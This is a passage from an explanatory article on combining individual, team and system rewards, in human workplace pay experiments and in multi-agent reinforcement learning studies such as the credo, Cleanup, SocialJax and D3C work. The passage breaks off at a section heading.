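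The company still gained from their help. At these speeds, a minute of helping produced 93 cents in total for the company's members, compared with 57 cents from a minute of working for oneself. The helper's own earnings fell to 23 cents a minute. A manager who judged employees by their individual output would see slower work and might miss the larger benefit to the other team.

### Paying for individual and team results

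Many employers try to get both effort and cooperation by rewarding both individual and team performance. According to *Adding Tournament to Tournament*, 525 of 1,780 manufacturing plants in one US sample used both group and individual performance measures. Some employers add a third level. At a Merck pharmaceutical plant in Wilson, North Carolina, workers could nominate colleagues for individual awards, managers gave stock options to whole teams, and everyone received extra pay when the plant met its yearly goals. Computer scientists combine rewards for learning agents in much the same way.

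Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2011), in *Mixing Individual Incentives and Group Incentives*, argue that combining the two can create a social dilemma. An employee paid only for the team's results has a direct financial reason to help an overloaded colleague. If part of her pay depends on her own results, time spent helping may cost her money.

They tested this with 304 management students in 76 teams of four. Each team played a 30-minute computer simulation, guarding an area of airspace. Each player was responsible for one quarter of it and had four vehicles to identify aircraft and disable enemy ones. The team gained 5 points for disabling an enemy inside the restricted area, but lost 25 for attacking a friendly aircraft or an enemy outside the area. It also lost points for every second an enemy stayed inside.

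Barnes and colleagues gave half of the team's workload to one player and divided the rest equally among the other three. The busy player needed help, and the others could give it by disabling enemies in that player's quarter. Two teams took part in each session, under one of two pay schemes:

- **Group pay.** Every member of the team with the higher score received $10, and the members of the other team received nothing.
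- **Mixed pay.** Every member of the higher-scoring team received $5. Each player also competed with the person in the same seat on the other team, and the one with the higher individual score received another $5.

Under both schemes, a player could earn up to $10 and could expect $5 on average. The researchers allowed for differences in cognitive ability and workload when they compared the results:

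| Measure | Effect of mixed pay, compared with group pay |
|---|---|
| Speed in identifying and attacking enemies | Faster, by about 0.3 standard deviations |
| Mistaken attacks | About 0.5 more per person |
| Aircraft identified or attacked in a player's own area | 2.8 more per person |
| Enemies disabled in a teammate's area | 1.3 fewer per person |

All four differences were statistically significant. The average player disabled about five enemies in teammates' areas, so the loss of 1.3 was a substantial reduction in help. Identifications and attacks in a player's own area averaged about 60, so the gain there was only around 5 per cent.

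Barnes and colleagues expected errors to rise because players need to share information to avoid them. A player could not see an aircraft beyond her own radar range and had to ask a teammate about it or send a vehicle to look. Individual pay gives her a reason to act quickly and her teammate less reason to stop and answer.

Mixed pay may be better in jobs where speed matters more than accuracy. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that mixed pay keeps all the cooperation of group pay and adds the effort of individual pay. Because no condition used individual pay alone, we cannot tell how much of the cooperation the group half of the mixture preserved.

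The mixed scheme also added a $5 individual prize while cutting the team prize from $10 to $5. Players may have helped less because they were chasing the individual prize, because winning as a team was worth less, or both. If an employer adds an individual bonus without reducing the team bonus, helping might fall by less.

Other experiments suggest that individual incentives strongly influence behaviour when they are combined with group incentives. In one that Barnes and colleagues review, 60 pairs of students shared less information under mixed pay than under group pay, and no more than under individual pay. In *Effort Choices between Group and Individual Tasks in Mixed Incentives*, adding individual incentives to group incentives increased total effort, but adding group incentives to individual ones did not.

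Earlier pay schemes can also affect how people respond to a new one. Barnes and colleagues describe an experiment in which teams that first competed under individual pay and then switched to group pay still cooperated little, much like teams that had individual pay throughout. Another study looked at maintenance employees in 152 work groups that were used to individual pay. The groups that moved to mixed pay ended up with weaker norms of effort and cooperation, and performed worse. This result may reflect their history with individual pay as well as the mixed pay.

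Field experiments on team pay alone have had varied results. A team bonus raised productivity by 3 per cent in a chain of German bakeries, but bonuses had no effect in two chains of clothing shops. *Letting Down the Team?* reports two field experiments in which people worked in teams and could interact repeatedly, and team pay had large effects through social channels. In one experiment, people worked as if they valued a dollar for their teammate two-thirds as much as a dollar for themselves, and in the other, twice as much. They may have cared about their teammates or wanted to avoid letting them down in front of others.

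Concern for teammates solves the dilemma inside the team, but it can make the one between teams harder. In the earlier example with two teams of three, a token returns 0.5 to each teammate from the team account and 0.4 to everyone from the common account. A player who values teammates' tokens at two-thirds of her own values giving a token to the team at 1.17, so she prefers that to keeping it. She will choose the common account, which is best for everyone, only if she values an outsider's token at more than about 0.19 of her own. If she values her teammates' tokens at twice her own, that threshold rises to 0.42.

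## Training agents on a weighted mix of self, team and system reward

A learning agent learns from whatever number its designer supplies as its reward, so the designer can set how much the agent values a teammate's reward. An employer cannot do this with a worker. In 2023, Radke and colleagues did it to test credo, their mix of self, team and system reward. Their experiments are early work, with neural networks trained from scratch on two simple games. Later studies confirmed that a mix can beat full sharing in one of those games, but they also found games where full sharing works best.

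### The credo model

A credo consists of three weights that add up to 1. Self-focus is the weight on the agent's own reward, team-focus the weight on the team's average reward, and system-focus the weight on the average reward of all the agents:

credo reward = self-focus × own reward + team-focus × team average + system-focus × system average

In this model, an agent can belong to several teams, with a weight for each, but in the experiments every agent belonged to exactly one.

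Suppose that six agents form three teams of two, and one agent eats an apple worth 1. The credo decides how the reward for that apple is spread:

| Credo of all six agents | The eater gets | Its teammate gets | Each of the four outsiders gets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% self | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% team | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100% system | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 20% self, 80% team | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
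| 20% self, 80% system | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The six agents' rewards add up to 1 in every row, apart from rounding. When all the agents have the same credo, it redistributes reward without changing the total, so researchers can compare average rewards under different credos.

### When cooperation pays

Radke and colleagues first worked out the incentives in a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that cooperates loses *c* and gives its partner *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. Two cooperators get *b* − *c* each, and two defectors get nothing. If only one cooperates, it loses *c* and the defector gains *b*. The partner is a teammate with probability *v*.

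Whatever the partner does, cooperating instead of defecting has these effects:

- **Own reward** falls by *c*.
- **Team reward** rises by (*b* − *c*)/2 if the partner is a teammate, because the two average their results. If the partner is an outsider, it falls by *c*. The expected change is *v*(*b* − *c*)/2 − (1 − *v*)*c*, which simplifies to *v*(*b* + *c*)/2 − *c*.
- **System reward** rises by (*b* − *c*)/2, the average of the two players' changes.

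Cooperation therefore pays when

team-focus × (*v*(*b* + *c*)/2 − *c*) + system-focus × (*b* − *c*)/2 ≥ self-focus × *c*

The credo paper derives this inequality but prints a different condition, because in the last steps Radke and colleagues divide the team term by (*b* + *c*)/2 but not the other two terms. This makes no difference for fully team-focused agents, because only the sign of the team term matters to them. They should cooperate if *v* is at least 2*c*/(*b* + *c*), a condition Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) had already derived in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*.

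The mistake does matter when agents mix self-focus and team-focus. With *b* = 5, *c* = 1, *v* = 0.5 and no system-focus, the team term is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so an agent does better by cooperating as long as its self-focus is no more than half its team-focus, or one-third of the total. The printed condition gives a team term of 1/6 and a limit of one-seventh. It therefore predicts that an agent with 20 per cent self-focus will defect, although that agent does better by cooperating.

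System-focus can offset more self-interest than team-focus can, because help to an outsider counts as much as help to a teammate. With the same costs and benefits and no team-focus, cooperation increases an agent's weighted reward up to a self-focus of two-thirds. If the cost rises to 3, the limit falls to a quarter.

### Cooperation with outsiders

Radke and colleagues ran this game with 25 agents in five teams of five. The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much reward each action will bring. In every episode, each agent played with a partner. It saw the partner's team, but not the partner's identity or choice. Each experiment lasted a million episodes, and the researchers repeated it five times.

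In the main comparison, cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 5, and a partner was equally likely to come from any team. Fully self-focused agents soon defected on everyone, and fully system-focused agents cooperated with everyone. Fully team-focused agents quickly learned to cooperate with their teammates. Almost all of them also cooperated with outsiders, although their own team lost 1 each time and gained nothing.

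Radke and colleagues suggest two effects that could push an agent towards cooperating in general. Sharing rewards with a team makes the agent's reward vary less from one match to the next, and matches with teammates give strong positive feedback for cooperating. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

The learning method may also explain some of the cooperation. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) describes deep Q-learning agents that cooperated 78 per cent of the time in a mixed-motive public goods game without teams or reputations, even though the equilibrium was defection. Simpler Q-learning agents converged to defection in the same game. But the method cannot explain all of the results in the credo experiment, because the fully self-focused agents used it too and defected. An agent's habits with teammates may also have carried over to outsiders,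 since a single network chose its action for every kind of partner.

The penalty for helping an outsider was also small. The team reward split the cost of 1 among the five teammates, so the agent's own reward fell by only 0.2, whereas helping a teammate raised it by 0.8.

The researchers then varied the cost of cooperating and the chance of meeting a teammate, which gave nine versions of the game. Fully team-focused agents learned to cooperate in five of them, although the condition above favours cooperation in only one. In some versions with a cost of 1, agents that put 20 per cent of their weight on their own reward cooperated more when most of the remaining weight was on the team's reward than when most of it was on the system's.

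The condition does not predict this last result because it assumes that only the two players in a match share its rewards, whereas the system average in the runs covered all 25 agents. With 20 per cent self-focus and 80 per cent system-focus, cooperating lowers an agent's weighted reward by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and adds only 0.8 × 4/25 = 0.13, so the agent earns more by defecting. If the 80 per cent is on the team instead, cooperating with a teammate adds 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64. A small team's reward can therefore outweigh some self-interest when a large system's reward at the same weight cannot, because the team average is taken over fewer agents.

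The 2022 experiments show that cooperation with outsiders depends on how much it benefits the partner. Radke and colleagues divided 30 agents into teams, ranging from two teams of 15 to 15 teams of two. Teammates shared all their rewards equally, with no separate weight on self or system. Cooperating always took 1 from an agent's reward and added 2, 5 or 10 to its partner's. By the researchers' condition, defecting was more rewarding in 13 of the 18 combinations of team size and benefit.

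With a benefit of 5 or 10, every division into teams earned about as much as a single group of 30 that shared everything. With a benefit of 2, rewards roughly followed the incentives. The researchers looked closely at five teams of six and found that agents cooperated with teammates at both 2 and 5, but with outsiders only at 5. The system lost less from each refusal to help an outsider at 2, because an act of help adds 1 to the system's total when the benefit is 2 and 4 when it is 5.

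### The rules of Cleanup

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent only has to choose between two actions. Cleanup is harder because agents also have to work out who should do what. It takes place on a grid that is half river and half orchard. An agent earns a reward of 1 each time it eats an apple by moving onto it.

Waste builds up in the river, and no apples grow if it covers 40 per cent or more. Below that level, apples grow faster as the river gets cleaner, up to a 5 per cent chance per step at each spot in the orchard. An agent can remove waste with a cleaning beam, but cleaning earns no reward and keeps the agent away from the apples.

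Agents can also move, stay still, turn or fire a punishing beam. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), an early study with five players, punishing reduced the agent's reward by 1 and its target's by 50. Agents in the 2022 experiments rarely punished. Each saw only a 15-by-15 window around itself, and an episode lasted 1,000 steps.

Each agent does best by eating while others clean, but none can eat if nobody cleans. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* describes how researchers checked in 2018 that this is a real social dilemma for learning agents. They trained some agents that could not clean and others that could clean and received a small group reward, then mixed the two kinds. All agents earned more if everyone cooperated than if nobody did, but when four others cooperated, an agent earned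 more by defecting than by cooperating.

More capable agents can still have this problem. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested frontier models in a similar world where each saw only its own reward, and none fully resolved the dilemma.

### Too many cleaners or too few

Radke and colleagues trained six agents in three teams of two. The agents learned using proximal policy optimisation, a common method that changes a policy a little at a time. The researchers tried 21 credos, varying the weights on self, team and system reward in increments of 20 percentage points, and ran each credo eight times for 160 million steps. They measured the results over the last quarter of training.

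Fully self-focused agents earned the least. These are the results for four other credos:

| Self-focus | Team-focus | System-focus | Mean reward per agent | Usual division of labour |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 230.3 | Four cleaners, two pickers |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 305.5 | Two cleaners, four pickers |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 299.4 | Two cleaners, four pickers |
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 249.8 | Fewer than two full-time cleaners |

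The second credo earned 33 per cent more than full system-focus, and the third earned 30 per cent more. This difference is too small to say which is better. Full team-focus was also among the five best credos, all of which earned at least 30 per cent more than full system-focus.

Four of the six fully system-focused agents kept the river clean while two picked apples, though two cleaners would have been enough. An agent that switched from cleaning to picking would have raised everyone's reward, including its own, so the incentives were right but the agents failed to learn the better arrangement. With 20 per cent self-focus, eating an apple gave an agent a reward of 0.33 instead of 0.17, and two more agents learned to pick. The remaining cleaners still received 0.13 from every apple that another agent ate.

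In Barnes and colleagues' experiment on mixed pay, people helped their teammates less when part of their pay was individual. The agents with a little self-focus also did less of the unrewarded cleaning that helped the others, but the system gained because four cleaners had been too many.

The agents with 80 per cent team-focus reached the same division of labour in another way. Two of the three teams each split into one cleaner and one picker, and the cleaner received 0.4 from every apple its teammate ate. With 60 per cent team-focus, a cleaner's share was 0.3, and only one team divided the work fully. In a second team, one agent picked while the other cleaned some of the time and otherwise tried to benefit from another team's cleaning. The third team had no committed cleaner, and the river became too dirty for enough apples to grow.

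The paper gives apple counts from single, typical runs. Two pickers collected over 700 apples each under full system-focus, and four pickers collected about 600 each under the two better credos. Four pickers at that rate would collect about 2,400 apples, or 400 for each of the six agents, which is well above the mean rewards of 305.5 and 299.4. The means may include runs in which the agents divided the work less well.

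Team loyalty helped the system in Cleanup because a team that cleaned so that its own picker could eat also made apples grow for everybody. In the three-account game, by contrast, a token in the team account did not benefit outsiders.

The 2022 paper had already found this advantage with agents that shared all their rewards within a team. Six agents earned more when split into two teams of three or three teams of two than when they formed a single group or had no teams. The single group usually had four cleaners and two pickers, though in two of its eight runs it had three of each. When split into smaller teams, the six agents tended towards two cleaners and four pickers overall. Changing the pollution limit or the apples' growth rate made no significant difference to the results.

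### Who gets the apples

With three teams and only two cleaners, at least one team has no full-time cleaner. Radke and colleagues noted in 2022 that the third team free-rides on the other two, which makes rewards less equal than with two teams of three. This resembles the game of Chicken, since each team does best if the others clean, but all lose if everyone waits.

Both papers measure equality as 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, so a score of 1 means that every agent receives the same reward. The credos with the highest rewards also scored high on equality, but the researchers calculated the score after the agents had shared their rewards. More sharing therefore raises the score even if no agent's behaviour changes.

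Suppose that two agents from different teams only clean and the other four eat 600 apples each. The same work and the same harvest give these scores:

| Credo | Each cleaner gets | Each cleaner's teammate gets | Each member of the third team gets | Equality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% self | 0 | 600 | 600 | 0.67 |
| 20% self, 80% team | 240 | 360 | 600 | 0.80 |
| 100% team | 300 | 300 | 600 | 0.83 |
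| 20% self, 80% system | 320 | 440 | 440 | 0.93 |
| 100% system | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1.00 |

Full system-focus always scores 1, even if one agent eats every apple, because the scores measure how evenly the training signal is spread. Sharing the signal doesn't redistribute the apples. If the agents worked for three companies, the third company would end up with 1,200 apples and the other two with 600 each, unless the companies also agreed to share the harvest.

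### Later tests of the mix

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) later tested partial sharing without teams. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, they trained seven agents in a version of Cleanup. Each agent kept a fixed share of its own reward and divided the rest equally among the other six. They began with agents that kept everything, then lowered the share step by step.

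The group's average total was highest, at 4,613, when agents kept 25 per cent of their own reward, compared with 3,646 when they kept 33 per cent. When agents kept less than 25 per cent, the totals were slightly lower, at 4,289 and 4,313, but these differences were not statistically significant. In credo terms, keeping 25 per cent means a self-focus of 12.5 per cent and a system-focus of 87.5 per cent, because the system average includes a seventh of the agent's own reward.

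Recordings of one run show a change like the one in the credo experiments. Before sharing, three agents cleaned until apples appeared, left to eat them, and came back only when pollution had stopped new ones from growing. After sharing, one of the three cleaned full-time and picked no apples.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, tested partial sharing in nine games, again without teams. They varied how much a reward for another agent was worth compared with the same reward for oneself, from 0 (no sharing) to 1 (full sharing). The table shows the average returns in three of the games:

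| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

On this scale, another agent's apple was worth 0.4 of one's own in Radke and colleagues' best mix of self- and system-focus, 0.5 at the best level Willis and colleagues found, and 0.5 in Guo and colleagues' Clean Up. The agreement is only rough because the versions of the game and the numbers tested differed, but partial sharing worked best in all three studies.

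Full sharing produced the highest average return in five of the nine games, though some of the differences were tiny. These five included Commons Harvest, where apples grow back only if agents leave some uneaten, and Gift Refinement, where tokens become more valuable when agents give them away. Guo and colleagues suggest that the temptation to free-ride is particularly strong in Gift Refinement, so any self-interest does more harm there.

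The result can also depend on how rewards are shared. Guo and colleagues tried a second method, which gives each agent its own reward and subtracts a penalty when the balance between its reward and the others' differs from a target. In Clean Up, returns kept rising as the target became more altruistic, from almost nothing to about 1,411 at the most altruistic target. Even at that target, the formula still includes the agent's own reward, so the agent is not fully system-focused.

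There is also evidence that agents can learn to divide work from a fully shared reward. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which uses collective rewards to train language-model agents, cites a 2019 hide-and-seek experiment in which agents developed different roles even though they shared a team reward and policy parameters. Full system-focus may therefore be less of a handicap with other training methods or games. Full sharing held the agents back in Cleanup for reasons related to credit assignment, the problem of working out which of one's own actions caused a reward.

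The team result has had fewer tests. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (Radke and Tilbury, 2023) repeated the Cleanup comparison with newer software, twice as much training and four runs per condition. Agents with full team-focus again earned significantly more than agents with full system-focus, which this time settled at three cleaners and three pickers. Agents that adjusted their own weights earned 320 on average, compared with 264 for those that kept full system-focus. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023), a single reward-sharing team did best in Cleanup with two or four members and worse with more. All this evidence about teams comes from overlapping groups of researchers, whereas the studies by Willis and Guo and their colleagues support only the mix of self- and system-focus.

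### Equal teams with identical weights

Radke and colleagues gave every agent in a run the same fixed credo and made all the teams the same size. Real teams can differ in both credo and size, and differences in credo could let one team take advantage of another, as in the three-account game when one team gives to the common account and the other to its own. The credo experiments cannot show whether learning agents would take advantage of a more generous team, because no team had a more generous credo than another.

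When agents have different weights, the original credo formula may also produce rewards that don't add up to what the agents collected. Radke and Tilbury therefore changed the formula so that each agent contributes to the team and system pools in proportion to its own weights, and receives from them in the same proportion. An agent with no system-focus neither contributes to the system pool nor receives anything from it.

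Agents also need to know one another's rewards, which companies may not want to disclose. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies cooperation among agents that cannot observe one another's rewards. It includes a control that rescales an agent's own reward without using any information about the others, to test whether an improvement comes from taking others into account or just from changing the size of the reward. Radke and colleagues' experiments do not separate these two explanations.

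Two games are also a small basis for a general conclusion about team loyalty. In both, the system gains when an agent does more for others, at least until there are enough cleaners. Neither game sets the teams directly against each other, as the intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma does. In that game, a high team-focus would give agents a reason to make the whole system poorer.

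## Why fully shared reward can teach agents less, and how the weights can be set

In Cleanup, groups of six agents that shared every apple had the right incentives but ended up with three or four cleaners, depending on the experiment, when two would have been enough. Du and colleagues explain that a shared reward is a single number, so agents cannot tell from it whose action produced it. Agents also struggle to tell whether a change came from a teammate trying something new or from chance. Some may stop contributing because they receive the reward anyway, which researchers call the "lazy agent" problem.

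### More rewards, but less information in each

Sharing makes rewards more frequent. If each of N agents independently earns a reward in a given step with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. (Radke and Tilbury print 1 − *p*^N, which is the chance that at least one agent earns nothing.) With *p* at 5 per cent, a lone agent gets a reward in 5 per cent of steps, while an agent that shares with five others gets one in 26 per cent. But each apple then gives the agent only a sixth as much reward, and most of the apples are unrelated to what it has just done.

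A simplified example shows how much harder this makes learning. Suppose that an agent's action raises its own reward by 1 and affects nobody else's. Each of the other agents' rewards varies independently, with a standard deviation of 1. The agent has to notice the effect of its action against this background noise. With the same weight on each of the other agents it shares with, the ratio of effect to noise is:

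ratio = weight on own reward ÷ (weight on each other agent's reward × √number of other agents)

For six agents, the ratio depends on the credo as follows:

| Credo | Weight on own reward | Weight on each other agent's reward | Ratio of own effect to noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% system | 0.17 | 0.17 (five agents) | 0.45 |
| 100% team, in a team of two | 0.50 | 0.50 (one agent) | 1.00 |
| 20% self, 80% system | 0.33 | 0.13 (five agents) | 1.12 |

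The number of tries an agent needs to detect an effect grows with the square of the noise. An agent therefore needs about six times as many tries under full sharing as with 20 per cent self-focus.

This helps an agent learn to pick apples, because eating an apple raises its own reward. Cleaning is different, because somebody else may eat the extra apple that it makes grow. When that happens under full sharing, the cleaner gets 0.17 from the apple and the ratio is 0.45. With 20 per cent self-focus, the cleaner gets 0.13, but the noise from the other agents shrinks by the same proportion, so the ratio is still 0.45. In a team of two, the ratio is 1 if the teammate eats the apple and zero if an outsider does, which averages 0.2 if each of the five other agents is equally likely to eat it.

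A little self-focus therefore makes the benefit of picking easier to detect, but not the benefit of cleaning. This helps a group with too many cleaners, as the fully sharing agents had, but would not help one with too few. The example leaves out the delay between cleaning the river and the growth of new apples, which makes cleaning harder to learn under any credo.

A designer who controls all the agents can share the reward fully and still work out how much each agent contributed. Du and colleagues review methods in which a central program sees every agent's observations and actions during training, after which each agent acts on its own. One method estimates how much the group would have earned on average if one agent had chosen differently and the others had not changed their actions, then credits that agent with the difference. Another gives each agent its own value estimate and adjusts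 the estimates until their sum predicts the group's reward. Companies that own competing agents are unlikely to give a central program that much access.

### How large a team should be

The 2023 paper *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* offers a theory of why having a few teammates helps agents learn but having many does not. Radke and colleagues start with a world that has two places, which we can call the switch and the store. Visiting the switch earns nothing, but it lets an agent at the store collect a reward. An agent must then visit the switch again before anyone can collect another.

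A lone agent never receives a reward while it is at the switch. If it has teammates, it gets a share whenever one of them collects at the store. If each teammate is at the store a quarter of the time, the chance that somebody is there is 25 per cent with one teammate and 68 per cent with four. The paper's first theorem is that in such a world, a larger team makes an agent more likely to be rewarded for a useful act that earns nothing by itself. But this helps the agent learn only if rewards are more common after it visits the switch than after it does something else.

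According to the second theorem, the information in the team's reward disappears as the team grows. The average of *n* independent rewards has a variance of σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of one agent's reward, so in a very large team everyone receives nearly the same amount whatever anyone does. (The appendix prints σ²/√*n*, which also goes to zero.) The proof measures information by how much the reward varies, which is not quite the right measure, because multiplying every reward by a large number would restore the variation without giving an agent any new information about its own actions. The ratio of effect to noise avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion. In a fully sharing team of *n*, it is 1/√(*n* − 1), which is 1 for two agents, 0.45 for six and 0.19 for thirty.

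Radke and colleagues tested the theory in four environments. One, 4-States, adds two useless places to the switch and the store. Another, Neural MMO, is a large simulated world where agents had to gather both food and water.

| Environment | One agent alone | Small teams | Larger teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-States | 25.2% of the best possible reward | 66.5% with two agents | Too many visits to the switch, too few to the store |
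| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Defected | Mostly cooperated, even with only one teammate | Close to random choices in a team of 30 |
| Cleanup | Less reward than a pair | Best results with two or four agents, half of them cleaning | Three cleaners out of six, two of them cleaning the same area |
| Neural MMO | No reward | Best results with two to four agents, who split the gathering | Agents got in one another's way |

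The 66.5 per cent figure understates how well the pair in 4-States did. About a third of all moves were random, partly because the agents had to explore and partly because the environment sometimes sent them to the wrong place.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with one teammate met that teammate in only 3 per cent of matches and still learned to cooperate with outsiders. The same unexplained cooperation appeared in the credo experiments. The result for the team of 30 is harder to reconcile with those experiments, where 25 agents that shared all their reward learned to cooperate with everyone at the same cost and benefit. The team size at which full sharing stops working must depend on details of the training as well as on the number of agents.

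Some of the decline in Cleanup and Neural MMO may also have come from crowding. Radke and colleagues compared average rewards per agent, and the orchard did not grow when they added agents, so six agents would have had fewer apples each than four even if they had learned perfectly. The duplicated cleaning is better evidence of a learning problem. In the team of four, one cleaner took the top half of the river and the other took the bottom. In the team of six, two of the three cleaners worked on the same half, and the third did little to increase the supply of apples.

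Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier found a similar advantage for agents not fully devoted to a shared goal. They gave agents a common task and individual preferences about how to do it, and proved that such agents can still reach an equilibrium with the highest possible task reward. In their experiments, some mixtures of preference and task reward led to better task performance than task reward alone. But a preference about how to work differs from a wish for more apples, and it may have helped for a different reason, such as giving each agent a role to settle into.

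Partial sharing still leaves some of the problem in place. Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, point out that any extra reward based on how well others do makes it harder for an agent to work out what its own actions caused.

### Letting agents adjust their own weights

Radke and colleagues found good credos for Cleanup by trying 21 of them. This would be slow in a more complex world, and the best credo might change as the agents learn. Radke and Tilbury therefore gave each agent two policies that learn at different speeds. The fast policy controls moving, picking and cleaning. The slow policy can change the agent's credo after every 96 episodes, based on the reward the fast policy has been earning. It chooses among the same 21 credos, and its seven actions either shift weight among self, team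 and system in steps of 20 percentage points or leave the credo unchanged.

All six agents began with full system-focus, which was known to work poorly. They ended up earning more than agents that kept that credo, but slightly less than agents with full team-focus. In the run that Radke and Tilbury describe in detail, three agents cleaned and three picked at first. One of the cleaners then put more weight on itself and its team while its teammate contributed nothing to the team's shared reward. It later switched to picking, which produced the better division of two cleaners and four pickers. The agents' credos did not converge on a single mixture.

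Radke and Tilbury call these results preliminary. The experiment had no control in which credos changed at random, so some of the gain may have come from variety in the weights rather than from the agents' choice of them. The slow policy is also trained only to increase the agent's reward. In a social dilemma, an agent might earn most by keeping all its reward, and the experiment did not test whether agents that start out selfish would learn to share.

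Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *D3C*, started with nearly selfish agents. Each agent decides how to divide its own reward among all the agents, and at first keeps 99 per cent. From time to time, it tries a small random change to this division for a while. If its reward falls during the trial, it moves its weights in the opposite direction. Otherwise, it leaves them as they were. The total reward stays the same because agents can only give away what they have earned.

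The method comes from the price of anarchy, which is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Agents cannot calculate this ratio for a complex game, so Gemp and colleagues derived an upper limit on it that each agent can estimate from its own recent experience. Reducing that estimate leads to a rule much like "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player repeats a choice that went well and changes one that did not.

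One test of D3C used a road network with four drivers. Without a shortcut, each trip takes 65 minutes. When the shortcut opens, each driver saves time by using it, whatever the others do, but when all four use it, each trip takes 80 minutes. Selfish learners settled on the 80-minute outcome, while agents using D3C came close to the best possible times.

In a five-player version of Cleanup, D3C agents earned more than selfish ones, individually and in total. They took turns cleaning, so all of them ate some apples. Agents that shared all their reward always split into three pickers and two permanent cleaners. So full sharing does not always produce too many cleaners. Gemp and colleagues treat full sharing as the benchmark their method should approach.

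D3C agents can share different amounts with different agents, so they could form teams that no designer planned. The method does not require these teams to be good for outsiders. The agents must also announce their rewards to one another, as in the credo model.

A designer can instead change the weights on a schedule. OpenAI Five was a team of five agents that played a video game. Gemp and colleagues report that its developers increased a "team spirit" setting by hand during training. Early on, each agent kept 76 per cent of its own reward and received 6 per cent of each teammate's. By the end, all five shared their rewards equally. This gave the agents a clearer signal while they were learning basic skills, and a shared goal later.

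Two papers from 2026 suggest that agents on the same team may need different weights. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a small example in which two agents each choose a number. The team does best when the numbers are a set distance apart and average zero, and two additional goals pull the agents towards +1 and −1. If both agents weigh these goals in the same way, the best team score they can reach is −1.5625. With suitable individual weights, they reach −1.5. If the agents swap those weights, the score falls to −1.75, so different weights help only when they suit what each agent contributes.

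*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to learn such weights. The designer fixes how the team should balance its goals. The algorithm then adjusts each agent's weights according to how they affect that agent's learning and, through it, the team's result. In both papers, the weights apply to different goals of a single team, so neither paper deals with conflict between a team and a larger system.

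### How much self-interest a group can tolerate

Another approach is to ask how selfish agents can be before cooperation fails. Willis and colleagues define a game's self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep, dividing the rest equally among the others, while cooperation is still in every agent's interest. If the level is high, agents need to share only a little of their reward.

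For a simple public goods game, we can work it out by hand. In the earlier example with four players and a pot that the experimenter multiplies by 1.6, a player who contributes one token loses 0.6 and each of the other three gains 0.4. If each player keeps a share *s* of her reward, contributing changes what she ends up with by:

−0.6*s* + 1.2 × (1 − *s*)/3 = 0.4 − *s*

A player gains by contributing as long as she keeps less than 40 per cent of her own reward. With full sharing, each player would keep 25 per cent. In credo terms, the 40 per cent limit corresponds to 20 per cent self-focus and 80 per cent system-focus.

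Nobody can do this calculation for Cleanup, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level from their training runs, in which agents started out selfish and gradually shared more of their reward. They looked for the largest share of reward that agents could keep while the group still did about as well as it ever would. Cooperation is hard to reach from a selfish start, so the estimate is cautious.

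For seven agents, the self-interest level was between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup and between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest, where apples grow back only if agents leave some on the trees. In Cleanup, agents that kept 29 per cent earned 4,173 on average, compared with 4,613 for those that kept 25 per cent. A gap at least that large had a 6 per cent probability of arising by chance, and Willis and colleagues counted anything below 10 per cent as a real difference. The more common 5 per cent threshold would have given a higher estimate.

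Willis and colleagues then trained new agents that had learned the games without other players. In both games, the agents did best when they kept the share of their reward given by the self-interest level, and worse when they shared all of it. The researchers think this is because agents with a larger stake in their own reward can more easily tell what they caused. Agents that kept slightly more than this level also learned to cooperate, but took longer.

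Even the best groups did much worse than they could have. In Commons Harvest, seven cooperating agents collected fewer apples in total than one agent did alone. When all seven shared their rewards, each would have earned more if six had stayed out of the way while the seventh harvested.

The method can also reveal that a game is not a social dilemma. In Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives a total of 2, split equally among all the agents. Sharing rewards slightly reduced the total reward in this game. Each kind of mushroom spreads when agents eat it, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones. The agents usually failed to learn this because the benefit came much later, when others ate the mushrooms that had spread.

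Agents may share more of their reward with teammates than with outsiders, so a single number cannot describe how much team loyalty a system can tolerate. Willis and colleagues suggest extending the measure to groups with several types of agents, with a separate rate of sharing between each pair of types. This could also work for teams.

### Favouring part of a network

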